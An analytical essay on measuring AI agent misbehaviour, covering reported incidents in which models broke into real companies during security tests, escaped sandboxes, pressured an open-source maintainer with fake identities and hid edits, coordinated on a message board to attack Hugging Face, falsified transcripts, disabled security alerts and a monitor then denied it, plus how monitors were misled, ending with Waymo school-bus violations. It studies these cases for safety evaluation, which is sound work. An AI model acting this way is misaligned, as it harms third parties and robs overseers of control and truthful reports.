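Anthropic also tested whether the problem was confined to hacking exercises. It gave models ordinary software and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox, the closed environment they work in. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst performer, but in its published results the older Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate, 70%. This result may matter more to most users than the hacking exercises, because everyday work rarely involves instructions to hack something, but it is not unusual for an agent to be blocked on a task and have more access than it needs.

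### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. The prompts had told the models they were offline, and such exercises often include realistic details, so it was arguably reasonable for the models to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Their reasoning also repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real company, which gave Anthropic "cautious optimism".

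By 31 August the company had partly changed its explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The September assessment examined the two alignment problems in detail. It called them biased reasoning, which means reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, which means being willing to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic conceded that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, given that they were based only on Claude's own statements.

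The main new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the transcript, change some of what it has seen, and count how often it takes the same action. If Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it mistook them for simulated ones, correcting the mistake should stop the attack.

The researchers replayed the test, adding evidence that the internet was real just before the point where Mythos 5 had committed itself to publishing a malicious package. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

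The researchers also showed each piece of evidence from the incident, in isolation, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly reached that judgment about 1% of the time. Some of this gap is defensible, because a model that has just read that it is offline has good reason to start out sceptical. But many weak signs should add up to strong evidence. If each of 100 independent signs were only 1.2 times as probable on the real internet as in a simulation, together they would multiply the odds that the system was real by about 80 million. The signs in the transcript weren't independent, but an initial statement in a prompt should not have outweighed all of them.

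Direct statements worked better than hints. When the researchers added a line stating that a host was on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when placed immediately before the next action, but only 40% when placed three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction.

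Resampling also undermined the most hopeful finding from July, because the best-behaved model, a research model, had probably been lucky. When Anthropic replayed that model from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance, it would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is nearer the truth. The result supports the company's warning in July against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

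Opus 4.7 failed differently. In its reasoning, it acknowledged that the company was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When given further evidence that the company was real, it still accessed the company's system in 67% of replays, down from 69%. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read pages. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the share to zero. Opus 4.7 could tell real systems from simulated ones, so a test of that ability would have missed this problem.

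Biased reasoning doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's record either. Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all had worse average scores than Mythos 5 on a separate test of biased reasoning, but they took severely harmful actions in only 21% to 39% of the simulated exercises. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training and did not find a single root cause. Adding more of the practice tasks that Anthropic had left out did reduce biased reasoning, from an average of about 4.1 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale where 1 is best.

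### The UK test, where internet access was intended

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

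The most serious incident involved Mythos 5, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents, but that finding clearly doesn't apply to this one.

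Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in total. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. It may be the most useful conditional rate available, because the internet was real and no auditor was trying to provoke the model. But the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the interval.

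The tenth run was one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and the other five models had none in 44. If all seven models had been equally prone to this behaviour, the chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten runs would be about 1 in 3,000. The shared accounts weaken this calculation too, but the environment alone probably doesn't explain why models in the same test behaved so differently.

The July explanation, that the models had trusted a false statement that they were offline, doesn't apply to AISI's test, where internet access was intended. AISI made other mistakes. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and AISI hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone. But AISI reports that some runs went wrong even when the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

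For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later replayed the incident with simulated responses. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The more evidence they added, the more often Mythos 5 answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. Even when the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

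Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's. Even so, an auditor who asks a model whether an action would be wrong may learn little about what it will do several hours into a difficult task.

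Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's model had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*). These cases make it unlikely that the problem is specific to Anthropic's training. They don't show whether the models or the tests were more to blame, since careless testing and reckless behavior by models could both be common across the industry. Estimating a rate from them would require knowing how many tests the two companies ran.

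### The best case for blaming the test set-up

The operational explanation is stronger than Anthropic's change of mind might suggest. All seven runs in its four incidents took place in one partner's environments, which were unintentionally connected to the internet, and Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if those environments had been sealed. The seven failures therefore have a common cause and are not seven independent pieces of evidence against the models.

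The design of the tests also made trouble more likely. Evaluators told models to attack something, set no limits on where to look, and sometimes left them no legitimate way to succeed. Security tests reward persistence, and evaluators run them thousands of times. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an approved way to give up, the model took that option every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint tried to quit eight times, but the software wouldn't let it stop, so it is hard to hold the model wholly responsible for continuing.

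Ordinary users would also have had more protection. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The classifier that supervises Anthropic's coding agent in automatic mode was less effective. It denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of those in Opus 4.7's attack, but only 7% of the research model's.

Most of this concerns how often the triggering condition arises, while the alignment evidence concerns how often a model misbehaves when it does. An evaluator needs both rates, because the overall rate is their product. Sealing every test environment would make the condition much rarer in tests, but the same model would still misbehave as often when someone gave it open access and an impossible task. The UK incident and the sandbox tests suggest that this second rate was high for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox,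 which suggests that developers can lower the rate.

Anthropic says its audits before release missed the problem because it had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no permitted solution. Repeating the old tests would therefore not have helped. Anthropic has since added a misconfigured exercise of this kind to its standard tests. It is still adapting its evaluations to include runs that last thousands of turns, more tasks that are impossible as specified, and settings with several agents.

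### What a clean record is worth when nobody is looking

In June 2026, Anthropic knew of no case in which Claude had broken into a real company during a test, even though the January break-in had happened about five months earlier. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything either. Anthropic admits that, except for some high-risk tests, it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact.

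How much a clean record proves depends on the detection rate d, the chance that somebody notices a failure when it happens. If failures occur at rate p, the chance of recording none in n runs is about e^(−npd), and the rule of three's upper limit on p rises from 3/n to 3/(nd). After 3,000 clean runs, an evaluator who notices only a tenth of failures can exclude rates above 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 1,000 with perfect detection. If nobody is looking and the victims don't complain, d is close to zero and the evaluator can't exclude any failure rate.

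A clean record is also weaker evidence that a model is safe when some failures go undetected. Suppose a dangerous model would be expected to have failed three times by now, and a safe one not at all. A clean record is 20 times as likely from the safe model as from the dangerous one if evaluators detect every failure, but only 1.35 times as likely if they detect one in ten.

The detection rate also depends on the kind of failure. People would notice a catastrophe without searching transcripts, but a model can read a stranger's files without anyone finding out for months. A clean record can therefore be good evidence against catastrophes but almost worthless as evidence against small intrusions.

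This distinction matters for METR's March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic's rating and wrote that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents". Neither METR nor Anthropic knew then that an early checkpoint of the model had broken into a third party's system in January.

The discovery is compatible with METR's review, which assessed the risk of catastrophic outcomes. The January incident exposed one person's information. METR relied on the record of the finished model in public use, whereas the break-in involved an unfinished model in a test without the usual safeguards. METR had also warned that Anthropic's alignment assessment could be missing misbehaviour, some of it possibly worse than the known examples, and an undiscovered break-in fits that warning. METR had recommended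 monitoring close to 100% of the company's internal coding sessions instead of 10%.

It should still reduce the weight that METR or anyone else gives to a few weeks without observed incidents. A small break-in may be an early sign of an AI catastrophe, as burnt O-rings were before the loss of a shuttle, and a reviewer who can't see the small failures lacks the best early evidence about the large ones.

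A clean record is stronger evidence when someone has looked for failures, though how much stronger depends on the search. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. However, Anthropic's first search missed an incident, so METR's initial scan could have missed one too.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found all four incidents it already knew about, but this is weak evidence that the search detects incidents reliably. Even if the four were a random sample of all incidents, the result would rule out only detection rates below about 47%, at 95% confidence. They were not a random sample, since Anthropic designed the search after finding those incidents.

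Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. When Anthropic ran part of its regular monitoring system on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. If the Claude models that reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts also read the reasoning, they could have missed other incidents for the same reason.

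Anthropic signed an agreement in or before September for METR to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate and fairly light METR assessment from October, based solely on Anthropic's August risk report. The incident investigation gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR could have people read a random sample of the runs that Anthropic's search had cleared and estimate how many failures the search had missed.

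## OpenAI's agent incidents: many failures or one cause

In March 2026, four months before its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published results from monitoring its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitoring covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did on one task) over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

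The monitor caught agents disguising commands, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not found any sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.

If "tens of millions" meant 30 million, the moderate alerts came to about 1 in 30,000. By the rule of three, the absence of alerts at the highest level would rule out a rate of serious misbehaviour above 1 in 10 million, provided that the monitor could recognise it. OpenAI said the monitor had also flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is only mildly reassuring, because employees mostly report what is easy to notice.

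The bigger problem was that OpenAI's monitors did not run on the security evaluations during which the July attack took place, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges. Millions of clean coding sessions gave almost no evidence of how agents would behave when attempting impossible hacking tasks with their safeguards off.

OpenAI's models also behaved unexpectedly in internal use. The company paused access to one internal model that summer, and it concedes that it cannot anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of evaluations. When it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

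### From notes in May to disabled monitors in October

Some of the failures took months to come to light:

| What agents did | When | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Left messages for one another in a shared software service | From 12 May | An internal team noticed in late May |
| Posted on a dormant German wiki | May to July | Outsiders reported it in September |
| Made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission | 26 June | OpenAI found it in September |
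| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
| Switched off alerts to the security team | 3 October | OpenAI disclosed it on 20 October |

According to SiliconANGLE, the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade before agents added roughly 17,000 posts. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had considered the incident similar to misalignment it had already disclosed.

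The Hugging Face attack was far more serious. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. It intended each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

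According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

The agents gained nothing from this. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed an automated scorer would check their method. They apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

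OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but advised that the evaluation could continue. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage. Rebuilding the affected service wiped the messages, and OpenAI restarted its security evaluations on 7 July.

In September OpenAI adopted a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six reports, which involved invented data and notes in which a model told its future self not to be subservient, among other things. By 16 October the total was 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI added four cases that week, all from June, and had not known about three of them until August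 or September.

In two cases from October, agents interfered with monitoring. A GPT-6.1 Sol agent disabled alerts to OpenAI's security team, citing an earlier instruction not to send messages while it searched the workplace chat. A GPT-6 Astra agent removed a program's monitor to match the code it was copying from, then told the user it had not removed it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

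### Seven hundred failures or one?

The 700 attacking agents had a lot in common, so they are weaker evidence against a claim that such behaviour is rare than 700 independent failures would be. About 95% were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved, although this set made up only 22% of the test. The agents also shared exposed credentials and tools, and took orders from one another. One agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent.

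Statisticians handle this with an effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. If n outcomes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The average of m independent outcomes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 700 agents, the result falls quickly as r rises:

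| Correlation r | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 700 |
| 0.01 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

Adding agents hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, a million agents would also count as about two.

Nobody seems to have measured r for the July attack, and the final count alone isn't enough to estimate it, because the total would have looked much the same if every agent had independently had a 90% chance of joining. The timing is better evidence of dependence. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and independent decisions would not all have changed on the same day.

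A few agents decided differently. Some read the board, judged the attack unethical and refused to take part, and others objected to particular tactics. So r was below 1, but a handful of refusals among hundreds of recruits doesn't suggest it was low.

A low rating can still be implausible when the attack is counted as one event. Suppose evaluators rated the chance of such an attack at one in a million per agent, then ran 20,000 agents. The expected number of attackers is 0.02, so 700 independent attackers would be practically impossible. If attackers always come in groups of 700, the expected number of groups is 0.02/700, and the chance of seeing one is about 1 in 35,000, which still makes the rating very hard to believe. A rating of one attack per 100 large evaluations would be much more plausible, which is another reason for evaluators to state the unit of exposure.

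The message boards differ from the attack because agents created them repeatedly. OpenAI wiped the first one in early July, and within about two days agents had built two more, the second by an agent unaware of the first. The old board was therefore probably not the root cause, and training is a likelier one. OpenAI believes that the behaviour began as a generalisation from tasks where it had taught models to work together, and it had trained the research model while the first board existed. The impossible tasks were also still in the test. So the attack is best counted as roughly one failure, but the boards show a tendency that continued after OpenAI removed its most obvious cause.

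Whatever causes an agent to fail can also cause a reviewer to miss the failure. METR had six days on site and over a thousand very long transcripts to review, so it delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that an action was malicious. If two reviewers each miss 10% of serious cases, 1% of cases will be missed by both when their errors are independent, but 5.5% will be when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

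### Long silences and sudden bursts

Dependence also changes the pattern of failures over time. Suppose a company runs agents in batches of 700, and each agent has an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If failures are independent, 1,000 batches should produce about 70 failures scattered over the whole period, and a record with none would be practically impossible.

Now suppose the failures have a common cause, which arises in one batch out of 5,000 and makes half the agents in that batch fail. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, and the correlation between agents in a batch is almost exactly 0.5. But the chance of seeing no failures in all 1,000 batches is now 0.9998^1,000, or about 82%. When the cause does arise, around 350 agents will fail at once.

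An evaluator who applied the rule of three to those 700,000 clean runs would exclude rates above about 1 in 233,000, but the true rate is 23 times that limit. The formula gives each batch an effective size of two, so the 700,000 runs are equivalent to about 2,000 independent runs and exclude only rates above 1 in 667.

The same correction applies to OpenAI's tens of millions of clean trajectories, which came from relatively few models, but nobody has published the correlation needed to calculate it. A supervisor who sees 350 failures in a day after years without any could also conclude that the model has suddenly changed, when it may have been equally dangerous all along. Clustering tests, like those for banks, would detect the dependence between failures, but only after the first burst.

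### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also produce correlated failures by influencing one another, without any shared fault in the tests. OpenAI says one pattern behind the July attack was that agents adopted goals from one another. In one case, an agent planning to run code on Hugging Face's systems paused because doing so went beyond its task. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

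Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of agents cheat when they work alongside a cheating agent, and 2% cheat otherwise. The overall rate then depends heavily on how many agents are exposed to cheating. If a tenth are exposed, about 6% of all agents will cheat. If nine-tenths are, about 36% will, even though the model is the same.

Tests on single agents miss most of this. They measure how often cheating starts, but not how far it spreads. Suppose each cheating agent leads an average of R others to cheat. When R is below 1 and the group is large, one original cheat produces an average of 1/(1 − R) cheats in total:

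- at R = 0.5, two cheats
- at R = 0.9, ten cheats
- at R = 0.99, a hundred cheats

When R is above 1, cheating can keep spreading until there are no more agents for it to reach. Halving the rate at which individual agents cheat will roughly halve the number of outbreaks, but each outbreak may be as large as before. Isolating the agents lowers R directly, and so would training them to distrust instructions from unauthorised peers, which OpenAI says it is now working on.

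The July attack is consistent with this kind of spread, since hundreds of agents switched to it after one of them posted a working method on the board. But the record doesn't show how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own. To find out, someone would have to run the same agents on the same tasks without a board.

### What incident lists count

Public lists of incidents are useful for learning how agents can misbehave, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often agents do so, because each list includes only what its editors could find and chose to include.

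The June 2026 version of METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases of agents clearly acting against users' intentions. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, picking the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating. It found 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. The list excludes incidents from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

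Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company can lower its count on such a list by publishing less. Anthropic may have a higher count because it described more cases in enough detail for METR to use, which is at least as likely as its models misbehaving seven times as often as OpenAI's.

METR also noted, correctly, that none of the 44 agents on the list had taken effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from logs. But soon afterward, in July, agents falsified parts of at least 96 of the transcripts that METR later examined, mostly in small tests, and in October agents switched off monitoring.

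The AI Incident Database collects published reports of AI harms and groups them by event. Its *OpenAI models* page, for example, lists six reports under a single incident, a Chinese surveillance campaign. The database includes the incident there because a developer allegedly used OpenAI's models to debug the surveillance tool, although the tool was believed to run on Meta's Llama. Counting reports would mostly measure press attention, and even a count of incidents would mix human misuse with model failures.

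The OECD runs a monitor that draws on news articles and also covers "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm. OECD's *AI Misalignment Leads to Harmful and Violent Outputs in Language Models* (2026) classes a laboratory study that reports no actual harm as a hazard. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) does the same with a company's warning about its own future models. Including such reports is reasonable for tracking concerns, but it means that a developer can raise the count by being candid about the risks of its models.

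A single entry in OpenAI's list can cover more than one occurrence. One of the first six entries covers 27, and another covers "many". The 19 entries therefore represent at least 45 occurrences, and probably far more.

The number of recorded incidents is a product of four things:

recorded incidents = runs × failure rate × share detected × share disclosed

If a company doubles its runs and halves its failure rate, it will have the same number of failures. But if it also raises detection from 10% to 50% and disclosure from 20% to 80%, its recorded incidents will rise 20-fold. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, which now monitors all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic and has a framework for publishing what it finds. Anthropic's count also rose because it searched its old transcripts.

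Disclosures of OpenAI's cases rose through September and October, but the incidents themselves peaked in May and June. Neither pattern is a reliable trend. OpenAI had good reason to search the months around the attack most thoroughly. Some of the June cases also took until September to find, so others from August or September may still have been undiscovered in October.

### Over-persistence or evasion?

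OpenAI has suggested that the October cases could be "benign" over-persistence, in which a model tries too hard to follow its instructions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet and is developing evaluations to test whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

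Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, took a much darker view of the July attack. Writing in a personal capacity, she said it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She pointed to the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their projects and their efforts to falsify records. She thought that within six months agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden, unauthorised presence inside an AI company, and she doubted there would be another warning as clear as this.

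OpenAI and Cotra disagree less than it seems. OpenAI also called the July attack a "warning shot", and used "benign" only for the later, much smaller cases. Cotra accepts that the July agents were not trying hard to hide from people. METR found that whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts, they said it was to fool the automated scorer. Cotra's "more than halfway" is a personal impression without a defined scale, so no observation could show that 20% would have been more accurate.

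But over-persistence does not fully explain what happened in July. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, in order to get information for the group. An agent whose only flaw was persisting too much at its own task should not sacrifice that task for others. Training models to cooperate might explain this behavior without any hostile motive. The behavior would still be dangerous, because a group of agents can keep a project going after any one of them has stopped.

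Further experiments could distinguish overzealous agents from agents that tend to evade monitoring. An evaluator could repeat the October copying task with two versions of the program, one containing a safety monitor and the other an equally dispensable usage counter. An overzealous agent should remove both about equally often, while an agent that tends to evade monitoring should remove the monitor more often. If the true removal rates were 10% for the counter and 30% for the monitor, 100 independent runs of each version would usually be enough to show the difference.

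The false denial needs a similar comparison. Zeal is a poor explanation because the task did not require the agent to lie, but models also misreport their work by mistake. If the agent denies removing the monitor much more often than it denies removing the counter, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

For the July behaviour, the evaluator could tell agents that people, not an automated scorer, will read their transcripts. Agents that falsify records only to pass the test should then stop. If they continue, or if they keep cooperating after finishing their own tasks, Cotra's reading becomes much more persuasive. The evaluator could also test whether over-persistence becomes much rarer, as it should, when agents have an approved way to give up on an impossible task.

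OpenAI has found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses in production. That doesn't explain why the agents compromised infrastructure, and the reduction may not be enough at scale. If half the agents misbehaved without these protections, a 100-fold reduction would leave 1 in 200 misbehaving, or 100 out of 20,000, and one of those could be enough to start a message board.

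The most direct test would be to rerun the model that led the attack, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. METR could not do so here because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

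## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses: a failure that returned after the fix

When developers find the cause of a recurring failure, they usually fix it and announce that the problem is solved. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, did this in November 2025 after its cars had repeatedly passed school buses that were letting children on or off, but more violations followed. The failure is easy to define because Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. It is also easy to detect in Austin, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses.

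### The violations and the recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US, began investigating Waymo on 17 October 2025 after a news report from Atlanta. A Waymo car had stopped for a school bus, then driven around the front of it and down its left side, close to children getting off. NHTSA listed only this case, but its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and concluded that there had very probably been other cases.

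FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the district's cameras recorded 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, or about 1.5 a week.

Waymo explained the failure in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars are programmed not to get in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, Waymo changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the change, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It linked 12 citations to the defect and reported no collisions.

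Austin ISD's lawyers pointed out in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November, that five of the 19 violations had occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a student was still in the road. These violations are weaker evidence against the fix than the district suggested, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November.

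Waymo cars committed at least seven violations in Austin after the fix, and these are harder to excuse than the earlier ones. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* describes one on 1 December, and Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* lists others on 11, 12 and 19 December and 12 January. These five bring the total to 24, the figure the district gave in mid-January. On 14 January, a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports another violation on 25 March.

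At least one of the seven had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot enforce rules, reconstructed the 12 January case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Blocking one route to the failure had left another open, as with a patched jailbreak.

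Neither federal investigation has reached a conclusion. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles, which will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query could lead to another recall. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. The NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause, and in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* the safety researcher Phil Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo replied to the new query that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

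### A good average with a bad exception

Waymo's main defence is its overall record. The company reports that its cars have 80% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers, 91% fewer causing serious injury, and 92% fewer involving pedestrians, figures repeated in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo also said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

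The school-bus problem could be serious even if all the crash figures are correct. A car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone does not count toward a crash rate, so none of the violations behind the recall affected Waymo's average.

Even a failure that did cause crashes could disappear in the average if the situation were uncommon. Suppose a driverless car has 80% fewer crashes than a human in ordinary driving, but ten times as many in a situation that makes up one mile in 1,000. If human drivers crash equally often in both, the car's overall rate relative to theirs is

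0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.21

The average improvement falls from 80% to 79%. For people who are always in that situation, such as children getting off a bus, the car is ten times as dangerous as a human driver. The Claude break-ins show the same gap between the overall rate and the rate in a specific situation.

It is less clear whether Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers around school buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers in Austin, or about 195 a week over a 36-week school year. Waymo's 1.5 a week in autumn 2025 made up roughly 1 in 130 of these. Its cars did worse than the average driver only if they were fewer than 1 in 130 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. The recall report gives no count of such encounters, although Waymo's safety board did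 look at how often human drivers pass buses before it decided on the recall. Human drivers also set a low standard, since five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car on 12 January.

The district had 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before the cameras. Its transport director attributed the fall since then to fewer repeat offenders, but Waymo kept offending. Waymo should be easier to correct than 7,000 motorists because its cars share software, which it can update in every car within two weeks, though comparing one motorist with a company that runs thousands of cars is a little unfair.

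The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Its crash record is a reasonable argument for keeping the cars in service, because if they are as safe as the company says, replacing them with human drivers for eight hours a day would probably cause some injuries. But the crash record doesn't show whether Waymo had repaired the fault.

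### Why driving alone can't confirm a very low rate

Could Waymo simply drive enough miles to prove that its cars are safe? Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how many it would take in *Driving to Safety* (2016). People driving in the US were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, by the reasoning behind the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive without a single death for

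−ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

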